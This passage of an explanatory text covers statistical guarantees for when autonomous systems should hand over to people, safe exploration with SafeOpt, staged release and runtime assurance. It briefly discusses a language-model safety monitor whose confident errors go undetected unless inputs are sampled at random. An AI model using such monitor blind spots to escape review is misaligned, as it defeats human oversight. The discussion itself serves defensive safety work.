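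The minimum here is 999 rather than 2,995 because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, whereas 2,995 error-free cases give 95% confidence based on the sample it did draw. A test by Angelopoulos and colleagues on outlining polyps in images of the gut illustrates the difference. They set the threshold 1,000 times, each time from a different random sample of 1,000 images, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. The mean share missed was 9.9%, but the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so individual thresholds often led to more than 10% being missed.

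The method also requires that extra caution never increases the loss. A robot that blocks a corridor while it waits for an answer may violate this condition. When the condition fails, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for such cases.

### A robot that asks for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested conformal handover on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In their method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. A conformal threshold, calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, determines which options are in the prediction set. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the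 robot should ask which one they mean.

Errors accumulate in tasks with several steps. If errors are independent, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. A threshold based on these scores covers the whole task.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items for a simulated person whose tastes the model only partly knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects away or threw them out. The team compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's raw confidence scores until they pass a fixed total, and with a robot that never asks for help.

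| Experiment | Method | Target | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Raw confidence | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | No help | – | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Raw confidence | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | – | 62% | 51% | None |

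In the food-sorting test, asking for help almost doubled the success rate, but KnowNo triggered at least one request for help in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target but the completed tasks did not, because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the robot can carry it out. It also holds only if the person always answers correctly and the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. When the team substituted GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, help requests rose to 86% and plan success stayed at 87%, as the theory predicts for a model with poorer confidence scores.

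Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo asked unnecessary questions about clear instructions much more often than its own method, which has the model reason about what is ambiguous. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) penalised the language model during training whenever a wrong option remained in the prediction set beside the correct one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, help requests fell from 12.7% of steps under ordinary training to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without help rose from 41% to 50%. On 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, requests fell from 11.7% to 6%, and 98% of the plans were correct. That last result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover it, because the new missions were not exchangeable with the calibration missions.

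### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The further conditions move, the more a guarantee can weaken. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that the expected rate of wrong actions can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If 2% of delivery notes are now of a kind that never occurred before, this distance is 2%, so a limit of 0.1% rises to 2.1%. That can make the strict target meaningless, whereas a 10% limit would rise only to 12%.

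*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured how shifted conditions affect language models that may abstain from a decision. Under these conditions, a standard conformal threshold with a target error rate of 10% averaged 12.1% and exceeded the target in 9 of 27 tests. A rule with a stricter statistical certificate averaged 4.7%, but it still exceeded the target in three tests and answered only 56% of cases, compared with 74% for the standard threshold.

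If engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can reweight the calibration records. For example, if night deliveries have become five times as common, each past night delivery counts five times. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* warns that large weights may require a larger calibration sample, because a few records dominate the result. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at every moment as calibration records accumulate, including under a shift, but only if the weights are given.

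In practice the weights are hard to obtain, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited use of conformal methods under shift to this difficulty. Its solution applies when the shift comes from a change in the system's behaviour, such as a software update. Engineers use calibration to set a cap on how much more likely the new version can be than the old one to take any action. They then don't need to estimate the weights, but the method does not help when the change is in the hospital rather than the system.

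### Adjusting the threshold during use

When nobody knows how conditions will change, the system can adjust its threshold after every decision. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose the update

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the tolerance that sets the threshold for decision t, and γ is the step size. The term err(t) is 1 if the right answer was missing from the prediction set and 0 otherwise. A lower tolerance produces larger prediction sets and more handovers.

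With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.02, each error lowers the tolerance by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002. Suppose the hospital renames several wards after the second delivery:

| Delivery | Tolerance α(t) | Correct ward on the list? | err(t) | New tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Yes | 0 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.102 | Yes | 0 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.104 | No | 1 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.086 | No | 1 | 0.068 |
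| 5 | 0.068 | Yes | 0 | 0.070 |
| 6 | 0.070 | No | 1 | 0.052 |

After six deliveries the tolerance has roughly halved, so the threshold moves from the tenth-lowest confidence among the 99 past notes to the fifth-lowest. More wards then appear on each list, and the robot asks more often.

It takes nine successes to cancel one error, so the tolerance holds steady only when errors occur once in ten decisions. If it falls below zero, the list includes every ward, no error is possible, and the tolerance starts to rise again. Because the tolerance can never go far below 0 or above 1, the errors cannot stay off target indefinitely. Over T decisions, the average error rate differs from α by at most

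(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

whatever happens to the data. In this example the bound is 46/T. It is useless after 100 decisions, when it allows a gap of 46 percentage points, but after 10,000 decisions the gap is at most 0.46 points.

With a larger step size, the tolerance adapts faster but swings more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict share price volatility with a 90% coverage target. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed threshold missed that target badly for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive threshold kept coverage about as close to 90% as chance variation would allow.

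The guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate, not the rate at any given moment. A system could meet a 10% target by handing over nine decisions in ten and getting every tenth one wrong. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one. The system also updates only after an error, which is too late if the error is irreversible. With a strict target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.02, one error would make the robot hand over roughly the next 950 decisions.

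### Averages can hide a dangerous context

Suppose the robot misreads 3% of notes by day and 23% by night, when tired staff write them in a hurry. If a tenth of deliveries are at night, the overall error rate is 5%, which would meet a conformal threshold's 5% target. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

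Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of the error rate in each context separately. When a context includes continuous measurements, such as position or brightness, two situations almost never match exactly. The records therefore contain no case from the precise context, and can't rule out a sudden collapse in performance there. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that any method with such a guarantee must give prediction ranges that are infinitely wide on average in almost every such context. The equivalent for the robot is to list every ward and always ask.

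They also tried a weaker requirement, that predictions be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. If the hospital wanted an error rate below 0.1% in every context that accounts for at least 1% of deliveries, this approach would require an overall error rate below 0.001%, and about 300,000 error-free cases to confirm it.

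If performance changes smoothly from one context to the next, records from nearby contexts are informative, and coverage in each context can approach the target as data accumulate. But some limits are abrupt, such as the point on the runway where the skid marks that misled TaxiNet began.

Grouping recovers part of what is lost. The simplest version, Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each group, such as day and night. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that this works for groups that do not overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the guarantee to any finite collection of groups chosen in advance, even if they overlap, so a delivery can count as both "night" and "wet floor".

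These gains require more data, since ten separate groups that each need 2,995 error-free cases need 29,950 in all. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method of Gibbs and colleagues produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal, so a robot using it would ask more questions. Someone also has to think of the groups beforehand.

Dividing cases into groups also helps with some shifts. If night deliveries grew from a tenth of the total to half, the robot's overall error rate would rise from 5% to 13%, even though it was no worse by day or by night. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for shifts like this, where the mix of groups changes but the cases within each group do not.

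In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) show that one adaptive threshold can produce very different error rates in two contexts. They gave language models a mixture of questions from two datasets and set a target error rate of 10% among the questions answered. The error rate was 5–7% on the easier dataset and 16–21% on the harder one. When the two kinds of question arrived mixed together, GPT-5.4's overall error rate rose from 7% to 13.8% as the share of harder questions rose from 20% to 80%. Another language model marked the answers, and in a check it agreed with human markers 92% of the time, so marking errors could account for some of these differences.

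### Missing feedback

The adaptive update depends on whether the right answer was in the prediction set, and often the system never gets this information. The robot gets it when a nurse picks a ward from its list. But when a porter takes over and pushes the robot through a crowded lobby, nobody learns whether it would have managed alone. A system that is too cautious may then stay that way, because it never acts in the cases that would show it is competent.

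Lee and colleagues address the case in which users rate the answers they receive but a refusal yields no rating. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8 and the user marks the answer correct, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed that answer, so their method uses the one rating to update them all. A refusal shows only that stricter thresholds would also have refused. The method therefore draws its threshold at random, favouring those that have done well, and sometimes answers a question that its usual threshold would reject. In a simulated conversation with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among answers fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a system that always answered.

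Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the opposite case, in which the system receives the right answer only when it hands over. For example, a lightweight safety monitor for a language model might either judge an input itself or refer it to a person. If the monitor refers only doubtful inputs, its confident mistakes are never discovered. The method therefore refers some inputs at random, regardless of confidence. Out of T decisions, it refers a share of T^(−1/3) this way, which is 100 in 1,000 or 10,000 in a million. Random selection makes these cases representative of the rest.

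The expected share of decisions with the right answer in the prediction set then falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of decisions. This holds even if an opponent chose the sequence of cases in advance to be difficult. Ignoring constants, the shortfall would reach 0.1 percentage points only after a billion decisions, so random checks of this kind cannot support the $5,000 threshold in any realistic period.

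Feedback may also arrive irregularly. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, divide each update by the probability of receiving feedback, so if a person responds one time in ten, each response counts ten times as much. They tested this on a robot arm that wiped a line with a sponge. When the person changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for help more often. The guarantee again applies only over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for limited periods. Their model lets the chance of feedback depend on the situation and past events, but not on whether the robot has just made a mistake, as it often would in a hospital. If nurses report wrong deliveries but not correct ones, the robot's error rate will look much higher than it is, and if wrong deliveries go unnoticed,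 it will look much lower.

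## How can a system widen its limits without crossing them?

A system that acts only inside its certified limits collects no evidence about what lies outside them, and the people it asks for help can't always supply that evidence. A nurse can tell the robot which ward a medicine is for, but not how much room it needs to stop at a speed nobody has tried. Somebody has to let the robot go a little faster and measure its stopping distance. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to choose such trials so that none of them crosses the true safe limit.

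The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a system's best setting in few trials, updating a statistical model after each one. SafeOpt tries only settings that the evidence so far shows to be safe, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try any setting, including disastrous ones.

### How SafeOpt works

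The method needs a safety quantity that the system can measure, a threshold h that this quantity must not fall below, and at least one setting that is known to be safe. For the hospital robot, the setting is its speed. The safety quantity could be its stopping clearance, the distance left between the robot and an obstacle after it stops, and h could be 0.5 metres.

After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x, tried or untried. As in the domain score described earlier, a kernel sets how far each measurement's influence reaches, so the uncertainty is small near speeds that the robot has tried and grows further away. SafeOpt turns the two numbers into a lower and an upper confidence bound:

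ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)  and  u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

where β is the confidence multiplier. If the model predicts a clearance of 1.3 metres at 1.0 m/s, with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres and a multiplier of 2, the bounds are 1.1 and 1.5 metres.

To certify untried settings, SafeOpt also uses a limit L on how fast the safety quantity can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

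ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings. Suppose the robot's clearance changes by at most 1.5 metres for each m/s of speed. At 1.0 m/s the lower bound exceeds the requirement by 0.6 metres, and 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, so the rule certifies every speed up to 1.4 m/s. At that speed the worst case is a clearance of exactly 0.5 metres. The robot has not yet gone faster than 1.0 m/s.

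SafeOpt then chooses the next trial from two overlapping groups of safe settings. Potential expanders are settings where a good result would certify new settings as safe. The upper bound at 1.0 m/s is 1.5 metres, and a clearance that large would certify speeds up to about 1.67 m/s, so another trial at 1.0 m/s could expand the safe set. If the upper bound at 0.4 m/s is 2.0 metres, a trial there could certify nothing beyond 1.4 m/s. Potential maximisers are settings that may perform best. If the robot can make at most eight deliveries an hour at 0.6 m/s and is already almost certain to make nine at 1.2 m/s, there is no reason to test 0.6 m/s for performance.

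SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds. Early trials tend to fall near the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty is greatest. Later trials alternate between the edge and the settings that look best.

### The exact guarantee

The original SafeOpt used one quantity for both safety and performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several separate safety requirements and proved a guarantee for the extended version. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe and that the measurement noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of known scale R. It also assumes a known limit B on the norm of the safety and performance functions. The norm is a single number that grows with a function's size and roughness, as judged by the chosen kernel. The multiplier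 must then be

β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have yielded about the functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things are then true together. Every setting that the algorithm tries meets every safety requirement, and after a finite number of trials the best setting found is within a chosen tolerance of the best one safely reachable from the start.

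The probability applies to a whole run, however many trials the run contains. With δ = 0.01, the chance of any violation during a run is at most 1%. A method that allowed a 1% risk in each trial would have about a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30 independent trials. But the guarantee does not account for severity, so an irreversible injury counts the same as a clearance of 0.49 metres.

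### Trials on a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of the method on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. The team tuned two numbers in the drone's position controller, which determined how strongly it corrected errors in position and how much it damped its speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways and settle. The team divided the range of settings into 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash, and started from a stable but poor controller. A setting counted as unsafe if the drone performed significantly worse than it had with the starting controller.

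Over 30 trials, the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller without trying any unsafe settings. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started in the corner of the range where the model was most uncertain, and the settings there make the drone unstable.

In a later experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated drone controller and again defined safety by performance alone, this time measured as the drone's average distance from its target position. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified sensor noise, and the team stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a requirement that the drone's angular velocity stay below 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that is about to lose control tends to rock back and forth. With both requirements in place, the algorithm stopped expanding its range of settings before it reached the dangerous ones.

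In the crash, the mathematics was correct and the algorithm kept the tracking error within bounds, but that error was the wrong thing to measure. Similarly, the hospital robot could keep half a metre of clearance in every trial and still brake hard enough to throw glass vials off its shelf.

### Places the robot must be able to leave

A drone in a laboratory can test any setting next, whatever it tested last, but a robot exploring a building has to travel to each new place and may arrive somewhere safe that it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this problem. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a place only if the confidence bounds certify it as safe, the robot can reach it from the current safe set, and the robot can return to that set by passing only through certified places. If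 the robot can roll down a steep ramp to the hospital basement but not climb back up, SafeMDP leaves the basement unexplored, even though it might meet the first two conditions.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck. They demonstrated the algorithm on terrain maps for a planetary rover. The proof requires each movement to have a known and certain result, which is unrealistic for a robot whose wheels can slip.

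*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random movement, provided the probabilities are known. The method first uses the confidence bounds to find places that look safe. It then removes any place from which a slip could carry the robot outside the remaining set or leave it with no way back, and repeats this until nothing more needs removing. Finally, it checks every place where the robot might end up on the way to a target. Suppose a spot on a polished floor is half a metre from a staircase. The spot is safe, but the method rules it out as a target if the robot could slide onto the stairs while approaching it.

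These strict checks work for a finite list of places. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement of a safe return, so the robot may get stuck. They also let the robot lower the confidence multiplier by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum, when it can find no new places to go. After 69 reductions, a multiplier of 2 falls to 1. If the model's errors are normally distributed, this raises the chance that the true value at a given point is on the wrong side of the safety bound from 2.3% to 16%. A user may reasonably accept this higher risk to finish a task, but the robot lowers the multiplier where it has the least evidence.

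In the same work, a robot arm pushes bottles of unknown weight and friction without tipping any too far. The model records the arm's position relative to each bottle, so its measurements remain useful after a bottle moves. But a moved bottle can make a previously safe part of the table unsafe, which may shrink the safe set and remove the guaranteed way back.

### When the smoothness limit is wrong

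The certificate for 1.4 m/s depends on the assumption that clearance changes by at most 1.5 metres per m/s. The stopping formula given earlier supports this figure for a dry floor. With 0.1 seconds between decisions and braking of 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows by 0.1 + v metres per m/s, which reaches 1.5 at 1.4 m/s. On the wet floor, where braking is half as strong, it grows by 2.9 metres per m/s at the same speed.

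If clearance can fall by about 3 metres for each extra m/s of speed, the spare 0.6 metres allows an increase of only 0.2 m/s, so the rule should have allowed no more than 1.2 m/s. At 1.4 m/s the worst-case clearance is −0.1 metres, which means a collision. Even 1.2 m/s is safe only if the lower bound of 1.1 metres still holds, and it may not, because the robot needs an extra half metre to stop from 1.0 m/s in the wet. If the bound fell to 0.6 metres, the rule would allow no more than 1.03 m/s. Higher speeds are a problem on a dry floor too, since the rate is already 2.1 metres per m/s at 2.0 m/s.

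Smoothness is also most doubtful near the limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its error by a fixed number at every step. With a multiplier of 0.9999 the error dies away, and with 1.0001 it grows without end. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of one millimetre has almost vanished in the first case and grown to 22 metres in the second. The two multipliers differ by only 0.0002, and measurements well inside the safe region might be of little use in predicting such a sharp change.

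### When the confidence multiplier is a guess

The formula for β often gives bounds so wide that the algorithm cannot classify any new setting as safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. The first drone experiment used 2, so the theorem did not cover its 30 safe trials, though they are encouraging evidence about that drone.

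Fiedler and colleagues tested such guesses on 100 random functions with a known norm of 10, drawing 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With a multiplier of 2, the confidence band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. One version used the fixed multiplier. The others calculated the multiplier from a limit on the norm that was too low, correct or too high, with an acceptable failure probability of 1%. The table shows performance on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's true maximum.

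| How the multiplier was set | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm limit of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

When the norm limit was set too low, the average violation rate still met the 1% target. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer with only one robot can't rely on an average across functions. If the robot behaved like the worst function, about one run in seven would include a violation. Setting the limit too high is also a problem, because doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that could not start.

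An engineer cannot look up the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Trial and error does not work either, because an error here is the violation that the method is meant to prevent. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats the conclusion for control engineers: as long as safety depends on a limit to the norm, nobody can ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

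### Two repairs

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair, called LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. If a trial at setting x gives a measurement y, and measurement errors never exceed E, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The Gaussian process only affects which certified setting the system tries next, so a poor model wastes trials but causes no violations. If the hospital robot measures a clearance of 1.3 metres at 1.0 m/s, with an error of at most 0.2 metres, the rule again certifies speeds up to 1.4 m/s. The guarantee is also stronger than SafeOpt's, because no violation can occur if L and E are correct.

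On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached an average performance of 90.9%. The lack of violations was guaranteed, because the team calculated L from the true function and added 10%, and they knew the limit on the noise they had generated. The experiment shows that LoSBO explores well when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test what happens when L is wrong. L has an advantage over the norm in that an engineer can reason about it from physics or a detailed simulation, though that reasoning can still go wrong, as in the wet floor example.

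*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) instead estimates the norm from data. The 2025 version by Tokmak and colleagues generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, ranks them by norm and uses a norm near the top, roughly the 80th highest with their settings. A neural network's estimate can raise this value but not lower it. If the true function is drawn from the same source as the random functions, its norm is probably below the chosen value. Conformal thresholds rest on a similar ranking argument.

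The resulting guarantee is itself uncertain. With the team's settings, one can be 99% confident that a run has at least a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, probability of avoiding violations. SafeOpt's guarantee is 99% when the norm is known. The norm estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions tested, so the guarantee may be pessimistic.

The team also compared the two methods on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt caused violations with a limit of 1, and with a limit of 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the time allowed. The new method found the best setting and stayed safe. It also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

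The new assumption is that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that generates such functions in nature. The estimate improves with data, unlike a guess made at the start, but this assumption is as hard to check as the one it replaced.

### Safe regions out of reach

Even when its assumptions hold perfectly, SafeOpt can find only the settings it can reach through a series of certified steps. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain how to define this reachable region. It starts as the known safe setting and expands to include every setting that a sufficiently accurate measurement inside it would certify as safe, until there are no more to add. The best setting in this region is the best that a safe method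 can be expected to find, though a better one may lie outside it.

Suppose the hospital robot's tall shelf sways badly between 0.8 and 0.9 m/s but is steady at lower and higher speeds. If the robot has to test every speed on the way up, it will stop below 0.8 m/s and never learn that 1.2 m/s is safe, however many trials it runs from the same start. The engineers would need separate evidence about the faster speeds, perhaps from a test with an empty shelf, to give the algorithm a second starting point.

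Gaps also appear because most versions of SafeOpt check a finite grid of values. If the robot's speeds are 0.1 m/s apart and clearance can change by 1.5 metres per m/s, the lower bound on clearance must exceed the requirement by 0.15 metres before the next speed qualifies. A finer grid allows smaller steps but takes more computation, which rises steeply with the number of settings. The drone experiment used 100 values for each of two settings, which made 10,000 combinations, whereas six settings at the same resolution would make a trillion.

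Fiedler and colleagues describe the method as impractical for more than about three settings, and they offer a variant of LoSBO that searches the safe region without a grid. Tokmak and colleagues instead place a separate, finer grid around each tested point. In simulated tasks with six and eight settings, their method improved performance, while SafeOpt made no noticeable progress because its grid was too coarse. Bottero and colleagues also avoid a grid, choosing the trial expected to give the most information about whether an uncertified combination of settings is safe. All three approaches reduce the computation, but they still need more trials as the number of settings grows, because a limit might lie in more directions.

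### Limits that move

Berkenkamp and colleagues let limits vary with context by giving the Gaussian process the context as well as the setting, so that evidence counts most in similar contexts. In their drone experiment, the context was flying speed. They first tuned the controller while the drone flew a circle of one-metre radius at 1 m/s, then used those results to certify settings as safe at slightly higher speeds. They repeated this until they reached 1.8 m/s, beyond which the drone would have strayed too far from its path. The best settings changed as speed increased, since the aggressive controller that worked well at 1 m/s was unsafe at 1.8 m/s.

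The guarantee for this version holds only if the system already has at least one certified setting in every context it meets. In a context where it has none, it must stop and ask an expert. The system must also be able to measure the context. A robot without a moisture sensor would combine its wet and dry trials in one model and treat the difference between them as noise.

Change over time is harder to handle, because the version of SafeOpt with the full guarantee never removes a setting from the safe set. This is sensible if the function stays the same, but brakes wear, so a speed certified in January may be unsafe by June. An engineer could treat the date as another context, so that old measurements gradually lose influence. The robot would then have to keep repeating trials at speeds it had already certified, and someone would have to estimate in advance how fast the brakes wear.

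### Shadow running and staged release

Shadow running can provide evidence about a wider limit at almost no risk. A new version of a system receives the same live inputs as the version in charge, and engineers record its outputs without using them. For example, the hospital could have a new language model read every delivery note while nurses continue to choose the wards. After 2,995 confident readings without a mistake, the hospital would have the evidence calculated earlier for an error rate below 0.1%, without having let the new model send any medicine to a ward. Shadow running also shows what the system would have done in cases handed over to a person, which handover alone does not reveal.

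Shadow running works less well for actions that change what happens next. Suppose a shadow controller would drive at 1.4 m/s while the real robot drives at 1.0 m/s. After five seconds the two would be two metres apart, and the real robot's scans would no longer show what the faster one would meet. The recordings could show how far away the scanner usually detects people, but not how the robot brakes from 1.4 m/s or whether people step aside in time. Even months of recordings would also contain no data on driving in places that the current version avoids, such as wet corridors if the robot is barred from them.

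In a staged release, the new version takes control in only a small share of cases at first. Suppose the hospitals allow the higher speed on a randomly chosen 1% of the 3,000 trips that the earlier example's fleet of three hundred robots makes each day. A fault that occurs once in 100 trips would then appear about every three days, instead of 30 times a day, and engineers could find and correct it after a handful of incidents. But a fault that injures someone once in 50,000 trips would take four and a half years on average to appear at the 1% stage, and only 17 days after full release. A first month without incidents is therefore very weak evidence that the new version is free of such rare faults.

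A staged release reduces the number of people exposed to a fault but doesn't reduce the harm to each of them. Its results also depend on how the hospitals choose the trips. Starting with quiet wards lowers the risk, but success there doesn't show that the higher speed is safe in a crowded lobby. A random sample of trips is more informative, but it exposes people in the lobby to the higher speed from the first day. A compromise is to release the new limit one context at a time and sample trips at random within each.

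Counting only successes and failures discards much of the information in these trials. A robot that stops 0.55 metres from a trolley counts as a success, the same as one that stops with two metres to spare. SafeOpt uses the measured clearance, so a near miss narrows the certified range before a collision happens. Hospitals can record the same measurement during a staged release. They can also run the first trials at each new speed in a closed corridor with a foam obstacle, where a collision would damage only the foam.

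## How does a system keep a safe way back?

A system may pass its limit even after careful trials, and an alarm prevents harm only if a safe response is available when it sounds. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how he could not respond to a cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor's shouts over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at the average speed of the dive.

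### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component can override a main controller that nobody can fully verify. The main controller may be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network. One standard design, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them.

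Engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the switch. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated after each update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems that use machine learning because no amount of testing and verification before release can guarantee that the systems will encounter only situations their designers anticipated.

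The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between controllers and wear out its motors. Auto GCAS therefore keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Safety filters, another family of designs, avoid abrupt switching by changing an unsafe command as little as possible, but they usually have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

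### The recoverable set

A system can become impossible to save before anything has gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on, so the switch has to hand over control while the system is still in this set.

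For the hospital robot approaching a stationary obstacle, a state consists of its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the backup controller brakes. Some time passes between the moment the obstacle comes into range and the moment the brakes take effect. The untrusted controller is still driving during this delay, and in the worst case it is speeding up. The distance the robot needs is then

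D = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

where v is the speed when the obstacle comes into range, τ the delay, a the greatest acceleration and b the deceleration under braking. The table gives the distance on the wet floor, where b is 0.5 m/s², for a robot that starts at 1.5 m/s and can accelerate at 0.5 m/s².

| Delay | Distance needed at steady speed | Distance needed if the robot accelerates |
|---|---|---|
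| 0.1 s | 2.40 m | 2.56 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.00 m | 3.88 m |
| 1.0 s | 3.75 m | 5.75 m |

The new scanner detects a person at 3 metres. With a half-second delay, the robot has no margin even at a steady speed, and in the worst case it hits the person. It would have to travel below about 1.27 m/s to stay recoverable.

The set also depends on what the backup can do. A robot can stop and stay stopped, but an aeroplane cannot, so its backup might end in a safe circling pattern. For a software agent the nearest equivalent is undoing an action, which is not always possible.

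Switching as early as possible is safe but makes the system a nuisance. The designers of Auto GCAS measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy an alert pilot.

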